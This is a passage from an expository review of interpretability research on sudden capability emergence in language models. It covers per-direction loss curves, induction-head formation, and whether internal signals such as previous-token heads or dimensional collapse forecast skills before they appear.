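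Suppose that training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ at one checkpoint to $\theta_{t+1}$ at the next. For a token *x* and a direction *b*, which is a vector of length 1, the change in loss due to movement along *b* is roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The left factor is the slope of the loss on *x* along *b*, and the right factor is how far the weights moved along *b*. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, movement along *b* reduces the loss by 0.2. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, because they choose the directions in which the overall loss surface curves most sharply. Adding up the changes over training gives each token one curve per direction. A clustering program then groups the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

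They tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly matched positions in the answer, such as the thousands digit. Digits that required a carry made up at most 51% of any of these groups, but 97% of one group when they used the curves for separate directions. About 36% of the groups based on separate directions had a break in their curves after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

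They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In this model, the method found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups had sudden changes along one direction.

However, the sudden changes often did not appear in the ordinary loss on the same tokens. In those cases, the model's predictions improved smoothly even if part of its internal learning was abrupt. The finding is therefore stronger evidence for sudden internal learning than against the metric-artifact hypothesis, which concerns the model's outputs.

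Their definition of a breakthrough is also broad. They count the point where a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. For each direction, the researchers excluded the roughly half of tokens whose loss rose along it, as well as those the clustering program marked as outliers. They say that how to choose directions is an open question, since one direction could still mix several concepts. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they tested it only on small models.

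### Gradual parts and several transitions

As in Barak's parity example, a sudden change in a skill can come from gradual changes inside the network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on a task that required induction heads, and the loss dropped sharply as these heads formed. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of the heads developed gradually, and their combined effect caused the sharp drop. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly describes models that slowly build internal features with little effect on performance, then suddenly master the whole task.

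In these cases too, the loss itself stays flat and then drops, so replacing exact match with a smoother output score would not reveal the progress. Researchers would have to measure something inside the network.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump in task performance can't show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones at about the same time. For example, Baherwani and colleagues found that two copying prompts share only some of their important attention heads.

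How sharp a transition is also depends on the data and the architecture. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared three models with about a billion active parameters each. The induction mechanism reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens in the model trained on the Pile, a standard text collection, and after 20 to 23 billion in the two trained on a different collection. Much later, many heads began to attend mainly to the first token of the text. This change was gradual in the Pile model and in one of the other two, which used a mixture of experts, but sharp in the third. Someone who saw only the sharp case could wrongly conclude that attention always develops this way.

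### Internal signs that come before a skill

If a mechanism forms before the skill it supports, developers might be able to predict the skill before it appears. Billa looked for an early sign in the number of dimensions a model effectively uses to represent a task's inputs. In every model, this number collapsed early in training and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the collapse always came before the model learned the task.

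But the collapse came so early that it could hardly have failed to precede the learning of the tasks. In the small transformers, it happened within about the first 1,000 steps for all eight tasks, while the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps for a logical deduction task in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The collapse reached its lowest point at step 32, and accuracy reached 24% only at around step 50,000. The 410-million-parameter model had a similar collapse, but its accuracy on the same task peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so a developer who took the collapse as an early sign of a lasting skill would have been wrong.

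Billa also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the next token of the answer from the model's internal state. Just before the smallest model learned two-digit addition, the probe got 75% of tokens right, while the model got 43% of whole answers right. Billa points out that these figures measure different things. If errors are independent, 75% accuracy per token gives about 42% on three-token answers, so answer length could explain the whole gap without any hidden knowledge. Answer length doesn't explain the result for copying five tokens as easily. There the probe got 81% of tokens right, which would correspond to about 35% of whole answers, but the model got no whole answers right.

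An ordinary continuous metric, the log-probability of the right answer, also gave early warning. It passed the midpoint of its rise in one-fifteenth to one-third of the steps that accuracy needed to reach 50%. At that point, accuracy was usually between 0 and 15%, so Billa does not count the model as having the skill. But this early rise is what Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, and measuring it requires no access to the model's internal state.

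A sign is more informative when it is part of a known mechanism. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used the previous-token head, an attention head that induction heads depend on, as its sign. After studying Pythia, the researchers fixed their thresholds and predictions, then tested them on two generations of OLMo models. In the first generation, the head had formed by 8 billion tokens, when copying was still below the threshold, and copying passed the threshold by 12 billion. In the second, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens and copying passed the threshold by 21 billion. Across seven sets of public checkpoints from three model families, copying never appeared before the head.

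The order was reliable, but the size of the lead was not, partly because public checkpoints are far apart. The skill can also fade after it appears. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, an induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from researchers who identified the mechanism in a finished model and then traced it back through old checkpoints. Fixing the predictions in advance improves on this, but the researchers could choose the previous-token head only because earlier studies had explained how induction heads work. For most abilities on Wei's list, nobody knows which internal part to watch.

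*What do Language Models Learn and When?* shows how to predict learning curves without a full explanation of the mechanism. It compares the internal representations a model forms for different tasks and finds that tasks with similar representations tend to have similar learning curves. The paper uses this similarity to predict the curves of composite tasks without testing the models on them.
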